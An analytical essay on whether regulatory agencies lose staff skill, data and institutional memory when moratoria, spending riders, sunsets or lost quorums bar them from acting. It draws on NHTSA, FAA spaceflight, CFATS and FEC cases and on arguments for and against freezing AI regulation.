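# Do regulators lose their capacity when they are barred from acting?

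## What it means to bar a regulator from acting, and what its capacity consists of

Regulators are public bodies that write and enforce rules on matters such as car safety, the security of chemical plants and the financing of election campaigns. Legislatures and governments sometimes forbid a regulator to use some or all of its powers for a time. Any such bar is a freeze, whatever its legal form, and it can last from a few months to more than twenty years. Regulatory capacity consists of what the regulator needs to do its job when the freeze ends, namely skilled staff, current data, analytical and legal tools, knowledge of its own past decisions, and working relations with the companies it oversees. If a legislature bars a regulator from acting on a technology for some years, then lifts the bar because a new danger has appeared, the regulator's ability to respond depends on how much of this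 capacity remains.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of motor vehicles, faced a mild version of this in December 2001. Since 1995 Congress had forbidden it to spend money on changing fuel-economy standards, and NHTSA took the ban to cover collecting and analysing data as well (Federal Register, 2002). When Congress lifted the ban on 18 December, NHTSA had gathered nothing for six years on what manufacturers could achieve, and by law it had to set the standard for light trucks of the 2004 model year by 1 April. It worked mostly from public information and from comments sent in by manufacturers and others. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler all supported leaving the standard at 20.7 miles per gallon, where it had stood since the 1996 model year. Toyota and Nissan sent no comments. NHTSA kept the standard there. That may well have been the right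 number, since the manufacturers said they had already settled their 2004 designs, but NHTSA had little means of checking what they told it.

### The ways to stop a regulator

A freeze can take away a regulator's legal authority, money or staff, and it can take one without the others. An agency may keep all its staff, for example, but lose the authority to use them. The effect depends largely on the legal form of the freeze, which determines what work the agency can still lawfully do.

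A moratorium is a freeze that a legislature sets by statute, usually with an end date. In 2004 Congress gave the US Department of Transportation, which acts here through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), power over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but the same law barred it from proposing rules on the subject for eight years. Congress has since extended this "learning period" several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The FAA may still write rules in response to a death, a serious injury or an unplanned event that carried a high risk of one. It also still licenses launches, protects people on the ground, sets qualifications and training for flight crew, and checks that operators have warned passengers in writing that the government has not certified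 the vehicle, according to its *Human Space Flight*. It may publish non-binding recommended practices. In 2015 Congress ordered it to report on the industry's readiness for regulation, so a moratorium can come with instructions to prepare for its end.

An appropriations rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use its funds for a named purpose. In *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, a study for Congress's research service, Copeland (2008) found four types in a single year's spending law: bans on finishing a particular rule, bans on regulating in a whole area, bans on implementing or enforcing a rule, and bans that hold until some condition is met. Existing rules stay in force under all four, and companies must still obey them even where no federal official may spend money on catching violators. A rider normally expires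 with the fiscal year, but Congress often repeats it. In one case, Congress kept forbidding an agriculture rule after the department had withdrawn the proposal.

Riders also have gaps. Copeland points out that an agency with fee income may be able to spend that instead, that it may issue guidance in place of a rule, and that states may enforce their own laws with their own money. How much preparatory work a rider stops depends on its verbs. The fuel-economy rider, in the text that GAO, Congress's audit office, reproduced in 2001, forbade NHTSA to "prepare, propose, or promulgate" any standard that differed from the existing one. "Prepare" is broad enough to cover gathering data, and NHTSA read the clause that way. A rider that barred only finalising a rule would have left the agency's analysts free to keep collecting data and drafting.

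A sunset provision ends a programme's legal authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the legislature can bar a regulator by doing nothing. The period between expiry and renewal is called a lapse. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme of security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might target, lapsed on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, announced in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* that it would no longer inspect plants, require them to report dangerous chemicals or hold them to their security plans. CISA could still encourage them and offer voluntary help. The lapse went further than a rider does, because it released the companies from their duties as well as stopping the regulator.

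A commission can also lose the power to act because too few of its members remain in office. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, needs four commissioners for a quorum. Garrett (2025) explained in a briefing for Congress that without a quorum it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law. The law stays in effect, the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, and the commission may resume enforcement once it has a quorum again. By December 2026 it had gone 19 months without one, the longest stretch in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Even so, candidates must still file their reports, and staff still maintain the database, which former commissioner Ellen Weintraub calls the agency's core function in WBHM's *The Federal Election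 Commission is down to 2 members*. Several other commissions have lost their quorums since 2025. One was the Merit Systems Protection Board, which could not hear appeals from federal workers whom the Trump administration had let go, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions*.

A stop-work order comes from inside the executive branch. An agency head, or an official acting for the president, tells staff to halt some or all of their work without changing the agency's statute, budget or payroll. The order's wording determines what staff may still do. An order that halts new enforcement cases lets research continue, while one that halts all work can even stop staff from maintaining a database. Companies still have to obey the rules, and a later official can withdraw the order in a day.

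Defunding an agency reduces its budget but may leave all its legal powers in place. It makes no activity unlawful, though the agency can do only what it can still pay for. Congress can defund an agency by appropriating less. A president can come close to the same result by leaving posts empty or by impoundment, which is withholding money that Congress has appropriated. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, find such tactics in the Nixon, Reagan and first Trump administrations.

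Congress can also use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to bar state regulators from acting. State officials keep their jobs and budgets unless their own legislature cuts them, and they can still do research, advise lawmakers and enforce any state laws that federal law does not override. A rider on a federal agency leaves states free to step in, but preemption can leave an activity without a regulator if no federal agency oversees it.

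### The parts of capacity

Freeman and Jacobs write that an agency's ability to carry out its tasks depends on its staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. For a freeze, it is more useful to divide capacity by what the agency would have to resume when the bar lifts. Capacity also varies by task. Staff who keep an excellent database of campaign donations may be out of practice at running investigations, and a single score for the whole agency would hide that.

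| Part of capacity | How a freeze could cost it | How one could measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skill, including tacit knowledge (skill gained by doing the work and hard to write down) | Specialists leave or move to other units; those who stay stop practising | Headcount and years of service in the frozen unit; surveys of managers; time taken over the first rule or inspection afterwards |
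| Data flows | Companies no longer have to report, or the agency may not pay for collection | Length of the gap in each data series; share of companies that go on reporting voluntarily |
| Models and legal groundwork | Nobody updates cost estimates, test methods, draft rules or the evidence behind them | Age of the newest inputs; whether the first new rule rests on fresh analysis |
| Records and institutional memory | Files survive, but the people who know why the agency decided as it did retire | Whether staff can find and use old case files; share of staff who worked on cases before the freeze |
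| Relations with industry | Inspections and consultations stop, and contacts on both sides change jobs | Number of site visits and meetings; take-up of voluntary programmes |

The parts of a regulator's capacity can fail at very different speeds. Data can stop arriving on the first day, and the loss also affects work that is still lawful. CISA had used the incident reports that chemical plants were required to send it both to oversee the plants and to keep its voluntary security guidance up to date. When CFATS lapsed, plants no longer had to send the reports, so CISA lost one of its sources of information for the voluntary help it could still offer. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes this loss and reports that some observers worried expertise would erode, both in the companies and inside CISA, where managers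 might eliminate or reassign posts. This was a forecast in September 2023, five weeks into the lapse, when it was too early to measure any erosion.

Skill is harder to measure than data, and researchers have used surveys and personnel records to do it. In an essay in Tushnet (2021), *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century*, the political scientist David Lewis reported surveys in which US federal executives judged their own agencies. The share who agreed that an inadequately skilled workforce was a significant obstacle to their agency's core mission rose from 39 per cent in 2014 to 60 per cent in 2020. These are opinions, and they may reflect things other than skill. Bednar (2025) combined a survey of executives who make rules with more than 115 million federal personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings, and found that policymaking capacity varies between agencies more widely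 than people often assume. Two agencies frozen for the same length of time may therefore start with very different levels of capacity. Personnel records cover the years before and after a freeze and give each employee's job and length of service, but they do not show whether that person could still defend a cost estimate in court.

### Decay, and what looks like it

Decay is the loss of capacity that an agency once had. An agency that has merely been inactive can look much the same from outside. In 2014 a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo ended in a crash that killed one crew member and injured another. Such a crash allows the FAA to write occupant-safety rules despite the moratorium, but the FAA wrote none. The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, had not recommended any. The lack of a rule is no evidence that the FAA lacked the skill to write one.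 Similarly, the FEC's pile of untouched complaints results from empty seats on the commission and is almost no evidence about its investigators' capacity.

Knowledge becomes obsolete when it loses value because the regulated technology has changed. Even if NHTSA had kept every engineer and file from 1995, the files would still have described the trucks of 1995, while members of the public writing to the agency in 2002 cited hybrid vehicles as proof that manufacturers could do better. A regulator that is free to act can update its knowledge as technology changes, but a freeze stops the updating. An agency with obsolete knowledge needs new data and training, and rehiring its former experts would help only in part.

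A regulator may also lack a capacity because it never developed it. Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of spacecraft occupants and suspended most of it in the same law, so the agency has never written the general occupant-safety rules that the moratorium covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* notes that some stakeholders doubt the agency knows enough to write them. If they are right, the agency did not lose this knowledge, because it never had it. The moratorium may still have done damage by keeping the agency from learning, but showing this requires an estimate of what it would have learned otherwise. Comparing its staff lists before and after the moratorium would not reveal the damage.

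### Separating a freeze from its companions

Even if an agency is plainly weaker at the end of a freeze than at the start, the freeze may not be the cause, because other changes usually accompany it. Politicians who want an agency to stop acting may also want it to be smaller, and may put someone unsympathetic in charge of it. Freeman and Jacobs distinguish substantive deregulation, which weakens or repeals particular rules, from structural deregulation, which undermines the agency's ability to do its work. A new administration can reverse substantive deregulation fairly easily, but structural deregulation is piecemeal and hard to see, and can do lasting harm. An administration can pursue both at once, in which case attributing every staff departure to the freeze overstates its effect. Specialists may also leave because the industry is declining and there is less to regulate.

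In Lewis's surveys, reported skill fell between 2014 and 2020 across the federal government, most of which was under no freeze. Lewis suggests that agencies may have recruited less able people, had too few people, or had staff with the wrong skills for new work in fields such as data analytics and AI, but his data cannot fully separate these explanations. An agency that lost skill during a freeze in those years might therefore have lost much of it without the freeze.

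The usual way to deal with this is a comparison group, but regulators seldom have a good one. There is only one FEC, for example. A partial substitute is to compare the frozen part of an agency with the rest of it. The fuel-economy rider did not apply to NHTSA's safety standards, and the FAA has continued to license launches throughout the learning period. But staff can move from the frozen unit to the active one. The active unit then gains what the frozen one loses, so the gap between them exaggerates the loss to the agency as a whole.

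It also helps to look at freezes that began for reasons unconnected with the agency's quality. CFATS is a fairly good example. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the bill then stalled in the Senate two days before the deadline. Some members did object to the programme's costs and its overlap with other rules, but Congress as a whole was not trying to weaken CISA, so any later loss of chemical-security expertise is easier to trace to the lapse. Even when a freeze begins this way, other factors can also weaken an agency's work. In the fuel-economy case, NHTSA lacked data because of the rider, but it also had only fifteen weeks before its legal deadline, and both contributed to its thin analysis in 2002.

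Proposals to freeze AI regulation, including by preempting state laws for a number of years, have given these distinctions practical importance. When such a freeze ended, officials would have to regulate a technology that had changed a great deal, using expertise that had barely begun to form before the freeze.

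## The case that capacity decays without authority

People who expect a regulator to weaken when it is barred from acting usually point to its staff. They argue that skilled officials accept government pay because the work lets them shape policy, and that a bar on acting removes this reward. The most capable officials then leave, those who remain stop learning, and good recruits go elsewhere. The argument comes from legal scholars writing about presidents who set out to disable agencies, and from political scientists studying why officials become experts.

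### How an agency can fail with its statute intact

Freeman and Jacobs made the legal argument in *Structural Deregulation*. A president can leave posts empty, withhold money, delay appointing a permanent head, give staff pointless tasks, sideline experts and disparage the agency in public. The statute doesn't change, but fewer people know how to use the agency's powers. These losses can compound, because an agency with a bad reputation struggles to recruit and an understaffed office has little time to train anyone.

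They give a mostly legal explanation for why the damage lasts. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court, and the next government can use the same procedure to bring the rule back. Staffing decisions don't require this procedure, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, exempts agency management and personnel from it. Courts also generally treat the president as outside the Act, so opponents often have nothing to sue over. A later president who disagrees has to spend part of a four-year term rebuilding the agency.

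Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, wrote that they had not been pessimistic enough. They put more weight on institutional memory and agency culture, which a court order cannot restore once staff have gone. One of their examples is the transfer of senior Justice Department lawyers from environmental enforcement to immigration. The lawyers start again in an unfamiliar field and their old office loses their experience, yet the department's headcount stays the same.

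Sitaraman (2025), in *The Secular Decline of the American State*, gives a more general reason, the "asymmetry of building and breaking". A government can dismiss an expert quickly, but it cannot quickly hire someone with decades of specialised experience. He therefore rejects the idea that one administration can run an agency down and the next can restore it, and expects rebuilding to recover, at best, only part of what was lost. Rebuilding also has few political sponsors, because voters focus more on policy than on administration and politicians get little credit for preventing a crisis. Sitaraman counts *Structural Deregulation* among the works that tie decline to Republican presidents, which would allow recovery under Democrats, though Freeman and Jacobs say that a president of any party could use the same tools.

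These accounts concern governments that target an agency's people, money and standing. A freeze may do none of that, so the decay argument needs a reason why losing authority would, by itself, drive people out or stop them from learning.

### Why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, start from the premise that officials must put effort into acquiring expertise. Mastering an agency's procedures, its records and the details of one policy field takes years, and much of that knowledge is worth little to any other employer. Officials will acquire it only if they expect a return.

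The paper turns this into a game between a legislature and an official over two periods. In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, D, and the official may choose any policy x between −D and D. The outcome is y = x + ω, where ω stands for everything else that affects the result, such as how an industry responds. On average ω is zero, and the legislature wants y as close to zero as possible. With D = 0 the official can only carry out the existing policy. The game runs in this order:

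1. The legislature sets discretion for the first period, D₁.
2. The official learns whether he or she cares about policy outcomes (a "zealot") or only about pay (a "slacker").
3. The official decides whether to pay a private cost, c, to become an expert.
4. An expert learns ω before choosing x. Anyone else has to choose without knowing it.
5. The official decides whether to stay. One who wants to stay succeeds with probability p, which represents job security. One who goes earns an outside wage, w, and a new recruit takes the post.
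6. If the official stays, the legislature sets discretion for the second period, D₂, knowing whether he or she became an expert.

The result depends on several assumptions. The outside wage is higher than the government wage, r. Zealots want a somewhat different outcome from the legislature. The benefits of expertise to a zealot exceed its cost, c, over two periods but not over one. Officials without expertise choose the same policy whatever their type, and new zealots in the second period become experts if zealots in the first period would have done so. The legislature cannot pay bonuses for expertise or punish officials for bad outcomes, so discretion is the only reward it can offer.

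Slackers never pay c, because their wage does not depend on it, and they leave for better pay. A zealot compares costs and benefits. Write V₁(D) for the policy benefit a zealot expects as an expert with discretion D, V₀(D) for the benefit without expertise, and z for the share of zealots among recruits. The zealot becomes an expert only if

(1 − pz) × [V₁(D₁) − V₀(D₁)] + p × [r − w + V₁(D₂) − V₀(D₁)] > c

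The first term is the gain from making informed decisions now. The factor 1 − pz reduces it because another zealot might have done the expert work if the official had left. The second term is the gain from staying on as an expert with more discretion, minus the pay given up by staying.

### What follows when discretion goes

If discretion is zero in both periods, an expert and a novice must make the same choice, x = 0, so V₁(0) equals V₀(0) and every policy gain in the inequality disappears. The left side is then −p × (w − r), which is negative and cannot exceed c, so nobody becomes an expert. Officials who are already experts leave, since staying means lower pay and no influence. Gailmard and Patty borrow the phrase "regime of clerkship" for this outcome, in which officials carry out the existing policy for a while and then move on. An appropriations rider that keeps an old rule in force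 and forbids any change to it puts the staff who work on that rule in much the same position.

The inequality also implies that damage can begin before a freeze does. Suppose an official has discretion today but expects to lose all of it in the next period. The second term is then negative, and the first is smaller than c, because c is too large for one period's gains to offset. The official therefore has no reason to keep learning.

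Gailmard and Patty built their model to explain why civil services offer secure jobs, not to study moratoria, so applying it to a freeze takes some care. They point out that zero discretion can be the legislature's best choice when a policy is simple or when officials' aims are far from its own. Most freezes leave some discretion, as when the FAA goes on licensing launches while barred from writing rules for passengers, and the remaining work may be enough to keep people interested. A freeze can also have an end date. An official who believes in the date might wait for it, although each extension makes the next date harder to believe. And some engineers learn because they like the subject, or because the skill will help them get a job in industry. The model leaves out the first motive, and Gailmard and Patty accept that the labour market already rewards portable skills.

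If government pays better than the alternatives, as it may in a slump, everyone in the model tries to stay, but a frozen agency still gives them no reason to become experts. This strengthens the decay argument, because an agency could lose its competence while keeping a full payroll, and a headcount would not show the loss.

Job security matters as well. The higher p is, the more a zealot will give up to become an expert, so a freeze that comes with threats of dismissal should do more harm than one that leaves jobs safe. Some historical evidence links secure careers to better performance. Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* cites studies in which police departments reduced violent crime and the US postal service worked better after merit systems replaced political hiring.

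Clark and Patty (2020), in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, extend this reasoning to emergencies. In their model, an expert leaves if a policy-maker chooses a policy too far from what the expert thinks right, and any later disaster does more harm if the expert has gone. A policy-maker with strong views may knowingly accept that risk, because keeping the expert would mean compromising on policy immediately, while the disaster might never come. Clark and Patty expect the worst failures in agencies whose experts disagree most with the government. Their example is the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017, when a new administrator moved it in a conservative direction and many career scientists left within the year. The example illustrates the model but does not test it. Still, it suggests why a legislature might not notice how much capacity a regulator had lost during a freeze until the regulator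 was needed.

### Who leaves when influence falls

Survey evidence supports part of this argument. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (Bertelli and Lewis 2012) uses a survey of US federal executives from 2007 and 2008, then the largest of its kind. Executives were more likely to say they planned to leave when they thought their agency's senior civil servants had little influence over policy. Those with a lot of knowledge that was useful only inside their agency were less likely to say they planned to leave.

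The second result depends on the job market. Economists disagree about which employees an organisation loses to rivals. Agencies will lose their weaker staff if they know who their best people are and fight to keep them, but they will lose capable staff if agency knowledge tends to go with skills that other employers want. Bertelli and Lewis found that where outside jobs were plentiful, agency-specific expertise no longer made people more likely to stay, and seemed to make them more likely to leave. This fits the view that capable people leave. If that view is right, a freeze would do the most damage in a field where industry is hiring.

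Proponents open with the Federal Emergency Management Agency before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when 15 to 20 per cent of its jobs were vacant. Many of the executives who had run the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left, some of them unhappy with political interference or with the agency's merger into the Department of Homeland Security. The agency lost their experience of earlier disasters and their working relations with state emergency managers. Nobody had barred the agency from acting, so the case shows what an agency can lose when staff leave, but not that a freeze makes them leave.

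Officials can also stay but stop investing in expertise, as the model implies. Richardson's survey of federal executives, in *Politicization and Expertise*, found that those who saw their agency as politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build expertise. Officials seem to react even before they lose influence. In Israel, where the government tried to curb the Supreme Court and replace ministries' legal advisers with political appointees, civil servants who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to quit and to put in less effort. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* attributes this partly to their expecting to lose influence.

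Applying these findings to a freeze is an inference. The surveys measured perceived influence, politicisation and intentions to leave, which many people never act on. A moratorium also differs from politicisation in a way that matters to staff, because it can take influence from everyone in a unit, including political appointees, without anyone suggesting that the staff are disloyal or bad at their jobs.

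### Forgetting in factories

Organisations can lose skill even when nobody means to weaken them. Economists and management researchers call this organisational forgetting. They have measured it mainly in manufacturing, where a plant normally needs fewer hours of labour per unit as it builds more units. If hours per unit rise again after production slows, the plant has lost some of what it learned.

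Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated that when Lockheed was building the L-1011 TriStar airliner, about 61 per cent of its production experience at the start of a year remained at the end, a loss of roughly 4 per cent a month. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had estimated much faster forgetting in the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Only about 3 per cent of the shipyards' knowledge would have been left after a year. Peter Thompson later used better records from the same shipyards and found far slower forgetting, so these estimates depend a good deal on the data behind them.

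Inspection resembles factory work. Inspectors visit similar sites and look for similar faults, and they probably get rusty when they stop. Writing a major rule is different, because an agency may do it only once in several years and each rule raises new questions. The docket also preserves the comments, analysis and legal reasoning, which should slow forgetting. On the other hand, a moratorium can stop rule-writing completely, whereas Lockheed kept building aircraft throughout. Managers can also see lost skill in a factory's wage bill, but regulators have no comparable measure. Benkard's figure is good evidence that practical skill can fade within a few years, but applying it to a regulator as a rate of loss would be a mistake.

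### An illustrative calculation

A simple equation shows how the separate losses combine. It is an illustration, and its rates are not estimates for any agency.

E(t+1) = (1 − q − o) × E(t) + newly trained staff

E(t) is the agency's stock of expertise in year t, q is the share that leaves with departing staff each year, and o is the share that goes out of date each year as technology changes. In this model, the stock is 100 per cent when the freeze begins, and nobody is trained to replace staff who leave. A departure rate of 6 per cent represents steady turnover, and 15 per cent represents an agency that people are keen to leave.

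| Departures a year (q) | Knowledge that ages each year (o) | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% | 83% | 54% |
| 15% | 0% | 61% | 20% |
| 6% | 5% | 70% | 31% |
| 15% | 5% | 51% | 11% |

Short freezes reduce capacity much less than long ones. After three years, even the agency with 15 per cent departures still has more than half its expertise, as long as its field changes slowly. The ageing of expertise matters more over time, and it would continue even if every official stayed. Sitaraman calls the general problem the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

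Recovery is slow under the same arithmetic. Suppose the agency left with 20 per cent after ten years goes back to losing 6 per cent of its experts a year, and each year trains new ones equal to 6 per cent of its original stock. That rate of training would have kept it level before the freeze, but after another ten years it will be back to only 57 per cent. To recover faster, it has to train people at well above its old rate, with few experienced staff left to teach them.

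The equation treats all expertise as alike and assumes it leaves in proportion to headcount. If the most capable people leave first, as Bertelli and Lewis's results suggest they may, the true loss is larger. The equation also assumes that no one is replaced, which can overstate the loss. An agency that kept training experts at 6 per cent a year, with departures at 6 per cent and no ageing, would lose nothing. Proponents of the decay argument therefore have to show that a freeze interrupts training, and they have two reasons to think it does. Staff gain tacit knowledge by doing the work, and a frozen unit does less of it. Good recruits may also stay away. Moynihan's *How Polarization and Democratic Backsliding Affect Public Sector Recruitment* describes studies in Israel which found that most potential recruits were reluctant to work under politicians they distrusted. Some avoided public service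 altogether, while others took jobs in non-profits or consultancies and waited for a change of government, so part of the lost intake might come back.

### Departures after ordinary elections

Critics can reply that officials leave whenever governments change, and agencies survive it. Senior civil servants leave in unusual numbers during a new president's first year, especially where the agency's outlook clashes with the president's, according to a study co-authored by John de Figueiredo of Duke University and reported in Hot Air's *The coming exodus of career civil servants* (2016). Good Authority's *Trump could dramatically reshape the civil service if he wanted to* describes research that tracked senior executives from March 2015 to July 2017, across the change from Obama to Trump. Those surveyed had served for 18 years on average. If agencies lose people this experienced every four or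 eight years and still function, departures during a freeze may be weak evidence of lost capacity.

The critics are right that the raw number of departures is poor evidence. Only departures beyond those the election would have caused can be attributed to the freeze, and the turnover studies were not designed to separate the two effects. The studies do support the idea that officials leave when they expect to have less influence, because an election that changes whom the president listens to also changes how much influence officials expect to have.

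The larger difference between an election and a freeze is in what happens to the successors. After an election the agency still has inspections to run and rules to defend, and newcomers learn by doing that work. In the equation, a single year of 15 per cent departures, with new experts trained at the usual 6 per cent, leaves the agency at 91 per cent of its former strength, and it then recovers slowly. Ten years of 15 per cent departures with nobody trained leave it at 20 per cent. A freeze lasting two or three presidencies could therefore do serious damage even if no more people quit in any one year than after a normal election, provided that their replacements had no chance to practise the work.

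## The case that capacity survives, or that little is lost

Most freezes stop only one kind of work, so newcomers at a frozen agency may still have plenty to practise on. Some people who doubt that freezes do much damage think an agency keeps most of its capacity as long as it keeps its money and its other duties. Others accept that capacity may shrink, but think that the loss is small or that the benefits of the freeze outweigh it. Evidence against one view can leave the other unaffected. For example, if a frozen agency lost all its specialists, the first view would be wrong about that agency, but someone who never thought the specialists were much use could still hold the second.

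### Why an agency might keep its capacity

Few writers argue that regulators generally keep their capacity when they are barred from acting. Advocates of particular moratoria mostly assume it, and the best evidence for it comes from research on other questions. The argument holds only if the agency's funding continues, its staff keep doing related work, and outside experts remain available.

Congress often keeps funding a programme after its funding authorisation expires. These authorisations, found in many US laws, state how much money a programme should get and until what year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 that had expired before 2026, and matches 512 of them to appropriations for that year worth $494 billion. But a programme can keep its legal powers after its funding authorisation expires, so these figures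 don't show that Congress would keep funding an agency it had barred from acting.

Related work is most likely to continue when a freeze is narrow. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) pointed out that states could still have applied their general laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products to AI companies. Federal agencies would have kept all their powers, including the power to write AI rules. A state investigator who wants to know whether a chatbot company deceived its customers has to get documents from the company, find an expert witness and learn roughly how the product works. Most of that experience would be useful later in enforcing an AI-specific law. But consumer protection cases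 usually begin after customers complain, so they give investigators little practice in judging a developer's safety tests before a product is released.

Most officials may also care less about losing authority than the decay argument supposes. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, start from assumptions much like Gailmard and Patty's, but add that the vast majority of officials have little influence over policy to begin with. In federal career records from 1988 to 2011, a change of president had little effect on departures across agency workforces as a whole. The exception was senior staff in agencies at odds with the president. In some of these agencies, political factors raised senior turnover by an estimated 30.9 per cent over the first three years, so an agency that would normally lose 20 senior people would lose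 about 26. Vacancies near the top also seemed to lead executives one level down to stay longer, in the hope of promotion.

If freezes work the same way, an agency could keep nearly all its inspectors, chemists and clerks. But it would lose some of the few people who know how to design a major rule and see it through. Those are the people it would need most when the freeze ended.

Another finding suggests that vacancies at the top of an agency need not drive staff away. In *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, Grossmann interviewed Amanda Rutherford, who with Taha Hameduddin studied US agencies where the top one or two political posts were vacant. Employees there reported higher job satisfaction and may have been less likely to leave. Rutherford thinks career staff may feel less political pressure and have more freedom to use their expertise. She cautions that the surveys predate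 the first Trump administration. Her explanation also makes the finding weaker evidence that capacity survives a ban on writing rules, because a ban takes away discretion that a vacancy may add.

Grossmann also interviewed Jaime Kucinskas, who had spoken to 66 career officials and contractors, none of them Republicans, during Trump's first term. She found them still strongly committed to their agencies' goals, even when the administration's actions alarmed them. This is some evidence that a sense of mission can keep people in their jobs when their influence falls, though interviews with people still in government cannot show how many others had left.

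The third premise is that a freeze cannot affect people the agency doesn't employ. When Congress imposed the learning period on spaceflight rules in 2004, it also ordered an independent study of passenger and crew safety. Twelve specialists from two universities and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that does space research for the US government, wrote the study, *Analysis of Human Space Flight Safety* (Seibold, Vedda and colleagues, 2008). The Aerospace Corporation later helped the FAA again, with research and recommendations on a safety framework for a report to Congress.

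Outside experts can supply analysis, but the agency still needs officials who know enough to write the contract and judge the result, and lawyers who can defend a rule in court. Even good advice isn't binding. According to SpaceNews, Congress extended the learning period even though RAND, a research organisation that assessed the industry's readiness under a 2015 law, had recommended no further extensions.

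Records are probably the easiest part of capacity to keep. An agency barred from writing rules can keep its dockets, test data and old drafts at little cost, provided somebody maintains the systems that store them.

### Waiting in order to learn

Some supporters of moratoria go further and claim that a regulator can know more after a freeze than before it. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, told a congressional working group that a pause would let policymakers and technical experts learn which problems deserve rules and test their predictions before acting on them. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, likewise argue that the best policy comes from experience and that early rules cut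 learning short.

Spaceflight companies have made the argument more concretely. In the magazine Aerospace America in 2024, the policy chief of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, warned that rules written then would be based on the vehicles already flying and could disadvantage companies with other designs. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* points out that Congress expected eight years of paying flights when it passed the original law, but that these only began in 2021. The Alliance wants the government to have those eight years of flights to study before it regulates. The FAA has done some preparation in the meantime, including giving Congress a list in 2017 of indicators for judging whether the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework.

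All this assumes that someone at the agency has the time and money to study the industry. R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which first set out Thierer's idea, proposes that Congress order federal agencies to review their existing policies during the pause. The review would cover which policies already apply to AI, whether they over-regulate it, and how AI could improve government services. An agency could complete this review without any of its staff learning how to test an AI system.

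Thierer's two main precedents are also little help in judging whether regulators recover their capacity, because neither restriction has ended. Congress made the 1998 moratorium on discriminatory internet taxes permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight learning period is still running.

The federation's policy chief also argued for waiting on the grounds that the FAA's space office was short of money and staff and did not yet have the expertise to write passenger-safety rules. If such weakness justifies extending a learning period, and an office barred from writing rules has little reason to build the missing expertise, the learning period could go on indefinitely.

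### What would refute the survival view

Staff departures alone would not refute the case that capacity survives, because its defenders could blame budget cuts or a change of government. The clearest counterexample would be a unit that kept its budget, headcount and related duties during a freeze, but then took much longer over its first rule than it had over similar rules before, or did the job noticeably worse. If well-funded agencies came back from long freezes at about their old speed, that would count against the claim that losing authority does the damage by itself.

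Critics reply that the premises often fail together. A retired Air Force general who ran the FAA's space office from 2019 to 2022 argued the other side of the Aerospace America debate. He said that an understaffed office has to put licence applications first, and he doubted it would prioritise a passenger-safety rule if it expected Congress to extend the moratorium again. Related work would then crowd out preparation. That work may also fail to exercise the right skills. He described rules for occupants as well outside the office's core expertise, because they involve life-support systems, which it does not regulate.

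In 2024 GAO reported that the FAA had been recruiting for ten jobs related to human spaceflight and had too few suitable candidates for four of them. It also credited the agency with setting up a committee to hear from industry about future rules. According to the space news outlet Payload, William Gerstenmaier of SpaceX urged Congress to double the funding of the FAA's licensing division, and Sirisha Bandla of Virgin Galactic backed an eight-year extension of the pause as a transition to stricter regulation. On their account, the pause would not make the agency ready, so Congress would have to pay for that.

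### Little to lose

Some people who think the loss is small doubt that there was much capacity in the first place. *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*, an essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, questions whether US states have the auditors, judges and technically skilled staff in attorney-general's offices that ambitious AI laws would need. A Rhode Island bill, for instance, would have made developers liable for some injuries their systems cause, and would have required courts to presume that the AI had whatever mental state the law requires. A New York bill relied on the attorney general to decide whether a developer's safety plan was reasonable. If a state has nobody who can do such work, a freeze takes away no existing capacity. But the essay doesn't count the specialists states have, and a freeze could still stop states from developing that expertise.

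Even where an agency has specialists, they may be less useful than their credentials suggest. Nielson (2021), in *Deconstruction (Not Destruction)*, grants that expertise matters and that agencies employ dedicated, well-trained people, but argues that real expertise "does not always exist". Officials may overreact to a shocking anecdote, set priorities badly or yield to interest groups. Relevant knowledge is so widely scattered that even conscientious regulators can understand less than they think. Many decisions also depend on values, on which specialists have no special authority.

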